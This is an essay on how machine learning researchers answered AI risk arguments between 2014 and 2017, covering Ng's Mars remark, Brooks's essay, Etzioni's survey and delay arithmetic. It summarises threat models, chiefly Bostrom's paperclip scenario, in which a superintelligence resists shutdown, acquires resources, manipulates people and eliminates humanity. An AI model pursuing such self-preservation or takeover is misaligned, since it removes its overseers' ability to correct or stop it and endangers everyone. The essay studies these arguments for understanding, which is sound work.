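# Why machine learning researchers dismissed early AI risk arguments, 2014 to 2017

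## The arguments researchers were responding to

Between 2014 and 2017, several of the best-known machine learning researchers publicly rejected or played down the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day endanger humanity. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which computers learn a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and by 2014 it had produced most of AI's visible successes. In the best-remembered remark, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about such a danger to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Researchers gave some reasons that concerned the idea itself and others that concerned the people promoting it and how they promoted it.

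The AI risk argument is that AI systems much more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, without anyone intending it. Because the harm is unintended, the argument differs from worries about armies or criminals misusing AI, and it is also separate from worries about lost jobs.

### Bostrom's version and Russell's

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford University, gave the fullest statement of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, Betz (2017) mapped the book's reasoning as premises leading to the thesis that if AI ability grows explosively, the extinction of human civilisation is a plausible default outcome. A default outcome is the one to expect if nobody finds a way to prevent it.

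The argument's first premise is that a system far better than people at strategy, persuasion and engineering could take control of the Earth's resources, and that the first such system might have no rival able to check it. The second, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that very little about a system's aims can be inferred from its level of ability, so a brilliant machine could have a trivial or absurd final goal. The third is that some instrumental goals, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, are useful for almost any aim. A machine with a harmless-looking final goal would therefore still have reason to resist interference and to take what people need.

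In a September 2014 interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom described the example that came to represent the argument. Imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have reason to eliminate people, even without malice, because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. Their bodies also consist of atoms that could become paperclips. Bostrom did not think that pulling the plug was an easy answer, since a system able to plan would foresee the attempt and guard against it. He also argued that a machine would not need a robot body to be dangerous, because it could manipulate people into acting for it.

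This kind of explosive growth is called an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is intellectual work, so AI systems that do it well can build better AI systems, which can build better ones still. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, and Bostrom quotes the passage. Bostrom avoided the popular word "singularity" because it had picked up too many techno-utopian associations. He also thought that superintelligence could arrive suddenly in another way. In *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a New Yorker profile by Raffi Khatchadourian, he said that the step from a village idiot to a genius might be trivial for engineers, so slow progress might not alarm anyone until very late.

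Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, made a shorter case in *Of myths and moonshine*, a 2014 comment on the website Edge.org. He wrote that the main concern "is not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality ..." (Russell 2014, quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*). A high-quality decision is one that scores well on the machine's utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. Russell saw two problems. The function may not match human values, which are very hard to define, and any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its assigned task.

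He supported the first point with an observation about optimisation. When a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can set, the system will often set the others to extreme values.

Suppose a factory can make 100*m* paperclips from *m* tonnes of steel, where *m* can be anything from zero to *M*, all the steel there is. If the objective counts only paperclips, the best choice is *m* = *M*, and the factory takes every tonne, including the steel in bridges and hospitals. Now suppose the objective also subtracts *L*(*m*), the harm to everyone else of losing that steel, measured in paperclips, and that the harm per tonne rises as steel gets scarcer. The best choice is then to stop at the point where one more tonne would do 100 paperclips' worth of harm. The machine optimises correctly in both cases, but the first objective is misspecified, meaning that it leaves out something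 people care about. Russell compared the outcome to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He said that optimisers "often" push omitted variables to extremes, and the qualification matters because a variable that has no bearing on the objective isn't pushed in either direction.

The two versions overlap, but Bostrom's book relies heavily on a fast transition after which one system has overwhelming power. Russell's comment requires only a very capable optimiser with a flawed objective and enough reach to do damage. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell described the intelligence explosion when asked about human-level AI, but he called the problem of value alignment, a utility function that "isn't quite right", the most convincing argument. Showing that an intelligence explosion could not happen would therefore have damaged Bostrom's case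 much more than Russell's.

Neither version of the argument included a date for human-level AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed a research institute devoted to the problem, tried to clarify the timing in December 2014 in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He wrote that he and Bostrom expected human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to begin early because they thought it would take several decades. He also conceded that the argument did not by itself establish a serious threat, since the technical problems might look easier after more research.

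Discussions of timing often use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but its definition varies. In a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, it means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Muehlhauser used a less demanding definition, AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, so forecasts for the two are not interchangeable.

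### Who made the case before 2014

Worry about AI is nearly as old as the field. Alan Turing argued in 1951 that computers would probably surpass their inventors and that people should expect them to take control. But early AI programs failed outside the laboratory and funding dried up. Researchers responded by splitting the problem of building intelligent machines into parts, such as vision and speech. According to Khatchadourian, questions about what would happen if they succeeded came to seem remote and a little silly, so researchers left them to outsiders.

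Two organisations took up these arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer with no university degree, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Muehlhauser directed the institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute within Oxford's philosophy faculty in 2005. His doctoral dissertation centred on a probabilistic argument about how long humanity will last. He had come to AI through transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. The main audience for his first paper on superintelligence was other transhumanists. He told Khatchadourian that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject and that academics stayed away for fear of being taken for cranks themselves.

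MIRI's methods were also far from those of machine learning. Its researchers worked mostly with mathematical logic and decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* explains that the institute worked this way because it favoured systems built from precisely specified algorithms, so that people could understand why they behave as they do. A trained neural network is nearly the opposite, because its behaviour depends on many numbers that no person chose.

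People around MIRI knew that their approach was outside the mainstream. In an October 2013 conversation about the institute's strategy, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, one participant said that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but thought that a designer who put safety first would build something very different. *MIRI update and fundraising case* describes the institute as relatively pessimistic about making advanced AI safe without new approaches more principled than current machine learning. MIRI later added a second research agenda, on machine learning.

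MIRI lists several of its 2015 papers as its own technical reports, with titles about Löb's theorem (a result in logic) and reasoning under logical uncertainty. Some of its work passed peer review, including a paper at a 2014 conference on artificial general intelligence, but a machine learning researcher who read only the field's main conferences would have had little reason to come across MIRI's work. The blog post *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) quotes one outside critic, a physicist working in machine learning, who found the papers on Löb's theorem interesting but noticed that none of the results had gone through peer review.

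The two sides had already met in 2009, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main professional association for AI researchers, convened a panel at Asilomar in California on questions including the long-term consequences of AI. Most participants doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, though David McAllester, who chaired the long-term group, said it would be hubris to rule out danger for fifty years with 99 per cent confidence. Bart Selman, a co-organiser, told Khatchadourian that the participants generally found the idea interesting but academic, because they thought it would not happen.

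### How the argument reached researchers in 2014 and 2015

Many researchers probably first encountered the argument secondhand. In August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably our biggest existential threat and compared developing it to raising a demon, which became the headline of *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also recommended Bostrom's book, and said in a talk in China that he could not understand people who saw no problem. These widely quoted remarks gave the argument's conclusion without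 its steps, so someone who knew only the remarks would not have heard about objectives or instrumental goals.

Headlines and film imagery distorted the argument further. Noema ran an August 2014 interview with Bostrom under the headline *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. According to the forum post *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), Slate told readers in its headline for an excerpt from his book that they should be terrified. The post itself introduced Bostrom with references to *Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Bostrom had objected to this comparison. He said films need heroes and a fight that someone can win, and he thought a sudden end with no fight was far more likely than a war against robots. Some coverage was more careful. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) opened with the paperclip example and set aside the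 image of the evil robot.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and technology critic, attacked the whole debate as a kind of religion in *The Myth Of AI* (2014). According to the editor's introduction, news reports about Musk and Hawking had prompted this prominent reply. Lanier summarised their position as a demand that the machines "must be stopped", although Musk's remarks at MIT had asked people to be "very careful". Russell contributed a comment to this exchange.

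Two months later Edge.org asked nearly 200 public intellectuals what they thought about machines that think. In its question, Edge quoted Hawking's sentence and mentioned Bostrom, then asked whether AIs would have feelings or expect civil rights. *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015) collects excerpts from the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers. These contributors were answering a prompt that mixed the AI risk argument with the questions about inner life that Russell had just set aside.

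Not every researcher who dismissed the arguments knew them only second-hand. In his Edge essay, Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author and a research director at Google, discussed a specific concept from Bostrom's work, a mind that thinks like a human but a thousand times faster. Oren Etzioni, another prominent sceptic, had replied in person after a talk by Bostrom.

The main events of the period run as follows.

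- July 2014: *Superintelligence* comes out in Britain, and in September in the United States.
- August to December 2014: Musk and Hawking give their warnings. Lanier and Russell publish on Edge.org in November.
- January 2015: AI researchers and safety advocates meet in Puerto Rico, and Russell's open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI appears.
- March 2015: Ng makes his Mars remark.
- November 2015: the New Yorker publishes its profile of Bostrom.
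- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go.
- June 2016: researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley publish a paper on accidents in machine learning systems.
- January 2017: a second conference at Asilomar produces a list of principles for AI research.
- July 2017: Musk warns US state governors about AI, and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg calls doomsday talk irresponsible.
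- December 2017: DeepMind presents AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

### The researchers who answered

Here, "machine learning figure" means someone who researches how to get computers to learn from data. The term includes Ng, who taught at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before he joined Baidu, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research laboratory and whose network designs underlie much of modern image recognition. It also includes Yoshua Bengio, who led a large academic group at the University of Montreal. Geoffrey Hinton, who divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google, had worked on neural networks since the 1970s. These four were among the most prominent people in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, which began to outperform older methods after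 2010. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University belonged to an earlier strand of machine learning and was president of the professional association that Horvitz had led.

Three other frequent speakers worked in areas close to machine learning. Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, is an AI researcher best known for work on extracting knowledge from text. Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Vincent Conitzer, then at Duke University, combines AI with game theory and economics in his research. Journalists tended to call all three AI experts, which is fair, but a roboticist's doubts are weaker evidence of what machine learning researchers thought.

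Press coverage also tended to pit famous outsiders against working researchers. Popular Science ran a headline that Gates feared AI but "AI Researchers Know Better". The blogger Scott Alexander answered such articles in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) with a list of established researchers who had taken extreme risk or a near-term leap in machine intelligence seriously. It included Russell, McAllester, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the neural network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had called Russell's concerns reasonable. Alexander chose people for their strong statements, so the list cannot show how common such views were. Some of them, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, welcomed the prospect of machines replacing humanity.

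## How to tell an objection to substance from an objection to presentation

An objection to an AI risk argument is about substance if it would still stand even if a respected machine learning researcher made the same argument in a technical paper. If it would lose its force, it is about presentation, meaning who made the argument or how they made it. The imaginary paper has to contain the same evidence as the original, because new experiments would change more than the speaker and the style.

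An objection to substance may concern timing (human-level AI is too far off to prepare for), mechanism (AI systems will not acquire the aims or abilities the argument assumes) or priority (other problems should come first). An objection to presentation may concern the author's credentials (they have never built an AI system), the venue (the argument appeared in a popular book), the style (it relies on thought experiments) or the tone (it is alarmist).

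Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers the risk undeniable, sorted the objections differently. Under "biased objections", his *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists the complaint that safety researchers do not write code, alongside the worry that safety work slows research down. Calling an objection biased judges why people make it, while the question about the technical paper leaves their motives open.

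Classifying an objection doesn't settle whether it is any good, and objections to credentials can be reasonable. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) examines experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack the evidence, or the skills to interpret it. One example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel-winning chemist who promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a medical treatment. A busy researcher who could not check Bostrom's reasoning might sensibly have treated his background as a clue to its reliability.

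But some questions need evidence and skills from several fields, and Ballantyne argues that experts in any one of them can easily overreach. The AI risk argument raises such questions, since it depends on how machine learning will develop and on what a rational agent would do with a given goal. Yampolskiy makes the comparison that an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put a building's emergency exits. Ballantyne adds that people can appropriately investigate a question outside their field even when they shouldn't hold a confident opinion on it. So an objection to credentials counts more against Bostrom's conclusions than against his proposal that people study the problem.

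### Rodney Brooks's essay, claim by claim

The roboticist Brooks combined both kinds of objection in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, a 2014 essay from his company's blog that the website Robohub republished that November. MIRI replied on 8 January 2015 in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, which also answered the philosopher John Searle's review of Bostrom's book.

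| Brooks's claim | Kind of objection | MIRI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The prominent people raising the alarm are "in tech but not AI" | Presentation (credentials) | No direct answer |
| Films have shown the same fear since 1968 | Presentation (style) | Bostrom's scenario differs from the films |
| Deep learning covers only part of intelligence | Substance (timing) | Agrees, but says the worry is about future general AI |
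| AI with intentions of its own will probably take centuries | Substance (timing) | Disputes the confidence |
| A malevolent AI would need real intent | Substance (mechanism) | Harm does not require malice |
| It would need dexterous hands or other tools, and a deep understanding of people | Substance (mechanism) | Answers only in part |
| The worry is "pure fear mongering" | Presentation (tone) | No direct answer |
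| The worry is "an immense waste of time" | Substance (priority) | Safety may need a long head start |

Most of the essay is about timing. Brooks wrote that deep learning lets a machine recognise an image of a cat without understanding what a cat is or wanting anything. The Roomba, his former company's robot vacuum cleaner, treats a person like any other obstacle and does not know that houses exist. He also doubted that faster computers alone would solve the problem. Engineers had built winged aircraft for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch as a bird does, mainly because they had lacked the mathematics.

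The remark about credentials takes up part of one sentence, and nothing later in the essay depends on it, though Brooks repeated the point in 2017. A MIRI report he cited, by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, weakens the point. It covered 95 predictions of human-level AI, and the experts' predictions did not differ from those of non-experts. If working in AI does not help people predict when human-level AI will arrive, a lack of that experience is a poor reason to ignore someone's prediction.

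MIRI accepted much of Brooks's argument and called the point about aircraft entirely correct, but complained that he had answered the wrong person. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, not Bostrom, had extrapolated from the growth of computing power and expected human-level AI by about 2029. In a 2013 survey of highly cited AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070, and Bostrom thought such figures gave too little probability to later dates.

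MIRI also argued that safety work could be worthwhile even if general AI was far off, since learning that it was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe general AI was 250 years away. Sotala pointed out that Brooks had said nobody knows when human-level AI will come, then confidently declared it too remote to worry about. That criticism of "centuries" is fair, but it gives no reason to think that useful safety research was possible in 2014. Some readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people took the AI risk argument seriously, also doubted that it was. In the thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, one commenter agreed with most of the essay and thought safety research "probably mostly premature". Another replied that starting early improves the odds, although much of the work would have to wait until it was clearer how general AI might be built.

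MIRI repeated Bostrom's point that a machine can do harm without malice. It gave the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that in 2012 lost $440 million in 45 minutes because its software efficiently did something the programmers had not intended.

That deals with malice but doesn't answer part of Brooks's claim about mechanism. As another commenter in the thread noticed, Brooks did not directly discuss machines that don't care about people, yet some of his arguments apply to them. An indifferent machine would still have to understand the world well enough to outwit anyone who tried to stop it. Brooks thought such abilities were centuries away, so he and MIRI still disagreed mainly about timing and how early to start preparing.

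MIRI did not directly answer the remark about credentials, but it mentioned that Russell, whom it called a leading AI researcher, had echoed Bostrom's arguments. It blamed part of the confusion on how the arguments had spread, since most researchers were hearing them indirectly or knew only "melodramatic headlines and tweets". It had made a similar guess about the contributors to Edge.org two months earlier, in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). One of them, the physicist Lee Smolin, thought that people worried about AI offered only a prediction based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. MIRI replied that neither it nor Bostrom argued this way. If MIRI was right, poor presentation also produced some of the objections to substance, because people were objecting to the version of the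 argument that had reached them.

### Remarks that fit both categories

Calling a claim "science fiction" can mean that it will not come true or that serious people should not discuss it. The 2009 Asilomar panel reported scepticism about "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. Those words describe who held the views, but the panel also doubted the claims themselves, including any large-scale loss of control, so it probably meant that they were unlikely too. Wilks (2019), an AI researcher, described Bostrom's book as "much more akin to science fiction" than to a technical or philosophical study. This is closer to a complaint about genre, which would not apply to a technical paper, though a listener could still have concluded that Wilks thought the scenario far-fetched.

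"There is no data" is an objection to substance under the rule, because it would apply equally to a respected author's paper with the same evidence. The remark can also be a put-down. *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2016) describes a panel that followed a talk by Bostrom at an AI conference in Phoenix. Etzioni got a laugh by saying the talk had no data, though he quickly granted that the problem made this unavoidable. On the same panel, Dietterich objected only to substance, saying he doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asking what experiments could test the idea.

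When a remark mixes both kinds of objection but its parts can be separated, each part is classified on its own. Brooks's "fear mongering" counts as an objection to tone, and his "waste of time" as an objection about priority. When a single phrase can be read either way, the words that follow may show which reading is right, as they largely do for the 2009 panel. If they don't, the phrase counts as mixed and isn't evidence for either side.

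### Why counting remarks does not show what deterred people

The reason someone gives for an objection may not be the real one. In 2016 a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, objected to substance by asserting that superhuman robots were probably not possible. The report gave no argument for this, and Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), suspected that the real cause was tribalism, an instinct to defend AI from what looked like an attack. Russell was a party to the dispute and was guessing at other people's motives, so his suspicion is weak evidence by itself.

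There is better evidence that a name can change what experts say about substance. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Among reviewers whose invitations named no author, 23 per cent recommended rejection when the manuscript carried only Smith's name, 48 per cent when it carried no name and 65 per cent when it carried only Inoua's. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name also rated the conclusions as less well supported by the data than reviewers who saw no name. The manuscripts were otherwise identical, so the name alone changed how reviewers judged the paper's content.

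The experiment also measured whether people would look at the paper at all, which is closer to engagement. Of those who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review it when the invitation named Smith, 30.7 per cent when it named nobody and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance, so there is clearer evidence that a famous name attracted readers than that an obscure one put them off. But Smith and Inoua worked at the same institute, and the experiment did not test how reviewers treat someone from another discipline, such as Bostrom.

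Researchers who object to the substance of an argument may also voice only an objection to its presentation. A researcher with careful technical doubts may give a reporter a joke about *The Terminator* because it is quicker than explaining those doubts.

Quotations are also a poor sample of opinion. AI Impacts, a research group that collects statements by leading developers in *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, expects "strong selection bias" in whom people quote and which statements they choose. Brooks's essay would look like an objection to credentials if a reporter quoted only its opening, or to timing if the reporter quoted only the passage about aircraft. Hardly any academic publications set out the sceptics' case systematically, so *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs it from popular media. Khatchadourian noted in his New Yorker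 profile of Bostrom that both sides had appeared in caricature because the debate took place on blogs and in the popular press.

The choice of survey question can matter as much as the choice of quotation. In 2016 Etzioni asked AI experts when superintelligence would arrive, treated "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that those who gave this answer did not see a threat. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review) that by this reasoning even Bostrom would count as unconcerned. They pointed out that the headline could just as easily have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

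Most researchers said nothing in public. After Bostrom's talk in Phoenix, Conitzer saw some people complain on social media that the invitation had given Bostrom credibility he didn't deserve, while others called for open-mindedness. Conitzer assumed that most of the field "shrugged and continued with their research as usual". Their lack of engagement needs explaining, but they left no remarks to classify as objections to substance or to presentation.

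### What each explanation predicts

Changes in researchers' behaviour are better evidence of why they objected than their remarks are. If they objected to the presentation, engagement should rise when a respected author makes the same argument or a technical venue publishes it, even without new evidence about AI. If they objected to the substance, a new author or venue should make little difference, and engagement should rise when the evidence changes.

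The subtypes make the predictions more specific. People who objected to timing should reconsider after unexpectedly fast progress, such as AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Those who objected to mechanism should reconsider after experiments in which AI systems pursue misspecified objectives in harmful ways. Those who objected to priority might reconsider if the long-term problem turned out to overlap with faults in current systems. Objections to credentials should fade when leading machine learning researchers make the case themselves, and objections to style should fade when the argument comes with equations and results.

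The two explanations can both be true, because presentation may determine who listens to the argument and substance may determine what they do next. Suppose 10 of 100 researchers listen and one of them starts working on AI risk. At that rate, a better messenger who gets 50 to listen might lead five to start. But if the argument persuades nobody who hears it, none of the 50 will start working on AI risk.

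Real events rarely change one thing at a time. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning, had authors from leading laboratories, described specific technical problems, and appeared three months after AlphaGo's victory. An endorsement from a respected researcher can also be evidence about substance for someone who has no time to check the argument. Funding changed as well when Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, for research on keeping AI beneficial. Conitzer received one of the grants. A researcher who applied for such a grant may have changed their mind about the speaker, about AI, or about neither.

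## Too early, and other problems come first

Ng made the comparison with Mars to explain why he did not work on AI risk himself. He made it in an interview with the news site Fusion, now online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Robohub linked to the article under the same title on 27 February 2015, so the remark dates from February, not March.

The interviewer asked Ng whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years if AI and computer hardware kept improving. Ng replied that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now", and gave the example of machine translation. He said English-to-Chinese systems had already processed almost all the text that exists in both languages, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very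 different way. The interviewer noticed that this did not answer the question about 40 years.

Ng said he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He imagined people dying of pollution on a colonised Mars hundreds of years in the future, and a critic asking how anyone could not care. But he said "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

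In the interview, Ng said that dangerous AI was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, and that he did not know how to work productively on anything so distant. He was more worried about job losses, because machines might displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers. Sentience and evil intent are not part of the AI risk argument, but all three of these claims would apply just as well to Russell's version of it in a technical paper, so they are objections to its substance.

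Ng offered little support for the date. The translation example showed a large gap between machines and people, but the size of a gap is not a measure of how long it will take to close, and he said he did not know whether to expect hundreds of years or thousands. The example better supports his claim about productive work, because if human-level AI will depend on algorithms that nobody has invented, it is hard to know what precautions it will need. Distance in time alone does not create this difficulty. Engineers can design stores for nuclear waste to prevent leaks thousands of years from now because they already know what the waste is.

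Overpopulation is also a slow problem that colonists on Mars would see coming for decades, whereas Bostrom thought progress in AI might alarm nobody until very late. Ng did not argue against that possibility, and his comparison is much less reassuring to someone who hasn't ruled it out.

### From "turning evil" to "killer robots"

Fusion put "killer robots" in its headline, but the article didn't quote Ng using the phrase. Ng used it himself when he shared the article on Google+. He wrote that he hoped the argument was over, because enough researchers, including Bengio and LeCun, had criticised the hype about "evil killer robots".

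In early 2016 he repeated the comparison on the question site Quora, in an answer that HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. He compared worrying about "AI evil superintelligence" to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and added that nobody had landed on the planet yet. In the Fusion interview he had been explaining his own choice of work, but now he was dismissing anyone's concern. He also wrote that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to misallocate resources to "a phantom". That word implies the danger doesn't exist, which is a stronger claim than the one he had made a year earlier, that it was centuries away.

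On 9 March 2016, the day after AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol, Ng told a conference in San Francisco that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He was more tolerant than he had been on Quora, and said he did not object to people starting committees on the subject as long as he did not have to join one. A year later Lynch (2017), writing for Stanford's business school, quoted a version of the comparison about "evil AI killer robots". By then Ng was also complaining that the hype whitewashed the more serious problem of lost jobs.

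By November 2017 the comparison was being applied to a different subject. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) described an open letter in which 116 technology figures asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, then quoted Ng's line about killer robots as the view of someone less concerned. But armies would build and use those weapons on purpose, and Ng had been talking to Fusion about machines that might turn on people centuries from now. A reader who saw only the 2017 version could easily have thought he was complacent about the arms trade.

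The short versions are also harder to classify than the original. "Killer robots" can mean that the danger is remote or that the people who fear it have watched too many films, so the phrase on its own is a mixed remark. The Fusion interview contains reasons that concern the substance of the argument.

### What "far off" meant for acting now

LeCun also thought human-level AI was far off. In Piatetsky's *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (2014), he called intelligent machines "clearly a matter of time", but warned that AI researchers had long underestimated the difficulty. He said a new technique makes them feel as if they are driving on an open highway, when they are really in a parking lot in thick fog, with a brick wall at the far end. Rule-based systems, early neural networks and several later methods had each brought a burst of optimism and then a backlash, and deep learning might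 do the same. He also did not believe in the singularity, because growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-shaped curve that later flattens.

In a Reddit question session on 15 May 2014, someone asked LeCun whether Yudkowsky's work on safe AI was premature. He replied that researchers were "still very, very far" from any machine that could threaten humanity's survival, so they had time to work out a response. But he also called the threat a problem "we have to take very seriously", as people had done with biotechnology and nuclear technology. In another answer he said that AI would arrive gradually and would be about as disruptive as indoor plumbing, vaccines or the car. FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* includes his view that researchers still had to get machines to learn well without labelled examples and to combine learning with reasoning. He expected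 both to remain big challenges for several years.

LeCun sounded less concerned in a 2015 interview with the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, although the questions were about the singularity and whether people would one day upload their minds to computers. He refused to say "never", but said that some things are so far out that "there's no reason to worry about it just now".

A video from around the same time suggests how the two remarks fit together. One commenter summarized it in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a LessWrong thread where "UFAI" means "unfriendly AI". According to this summary, LeCun agreed with Musk that important issues would arise once human-level AI was near. He thought people should talk about them but not act yet, because there was some risk but less than the public believed.

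Other people who expected a long wait disagreed just as much about what to do. Brooks thought worrying was a waste of time. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but not urgent. Muehlhauser wanted research to begin immediately.

"Far off" could also mean very different dates. Ng spoke of centuries, while LeCun was still talking about decades in April 2017 (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). The researchers in Bostrom's survey had given roughly the same estimate as LeCun, and on timing, at least, LeCun was closer to Bostrom than to Ng.

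### Etzioni's survey of AAAI fellows

Etzioni tried to show with numbers that experts were not worried. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the professional body that Horvitz and Dietterich had led, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honours for significant work, usually over at least ten years. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) lists the answers of the 80 fellows (41 per cent) who replied.

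| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the figures that September and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell objected in MIT Technology Review that he had never asked whether AI was a threat. Russell had taken the survey himself and chosen "more than 25 years". Bostrom had asked highly cited AI researchers about outcomes in an earlier survey, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

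The answer categories were also too broad to reveal much about timing. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and one who expected it in 2500 would have ticked the same box, so the survey cannot show how many agreed with Ng. The 20 who answered "never" rejected a premise of Bostrom's argument and are the clearest sceptics in the sample.

Dafoe and Russell also argued that a distant risk may still need early work. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The comparison counters the idea that 25 years is too far ahead to care about, but it doesn't answer Ng's complaint that he knew of no step that would limit the risk from AI. People already know that they can limit climate change by emitting less.

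Their other example was about overconfidence. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard came up with the nuclear chain reaction. Leading experts can be very wrong about what is coming in their own field, but the experts in LeCun's brick wall examples were wrong because they expected too much.

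Etzioni replied that November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous insult to Bostrom, repeated that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and said time would tell on the remaining disagreements. He did not defend the inference from "more than 25 years" to "not a threat".

Etzioni later proposed a different way to decide when to worry, which was to watch for warning signs that human-level AI was coming. His examples, summarised in the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, included fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. He thought it would be too late by the time a machine passed a full Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell the machine from a person in conversation.

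### What a delay would cost

Estimates from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) help illustrate what Ng and his critics disagreed about. The machine learning researchers surveyed gave median estimates of 15 years until a 10 per cent chance of HLMI and 40 years until a 50 per cent chance.

Suppose the probability rises in a straight line between those two points. It then goes up by 40 percentage points in 25 years, or 1.6 points a year, and the chance that HLMI has arrived by year *t* is

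*P*(*t*) = 10% + 1.6% × (*t* − 15).

Suppose also that researchers need 25 years to work out how to make such machines safe. This number is invented, and nobody in the debate had a well-founded estimate. If they start at once, they finish in year 25, and the chance that HLMI arrives first is 10 + 1.6 × 10 = 26 per cent. Starting 15 years later means finishing in year 40, which raises that chance to 50 per cent.

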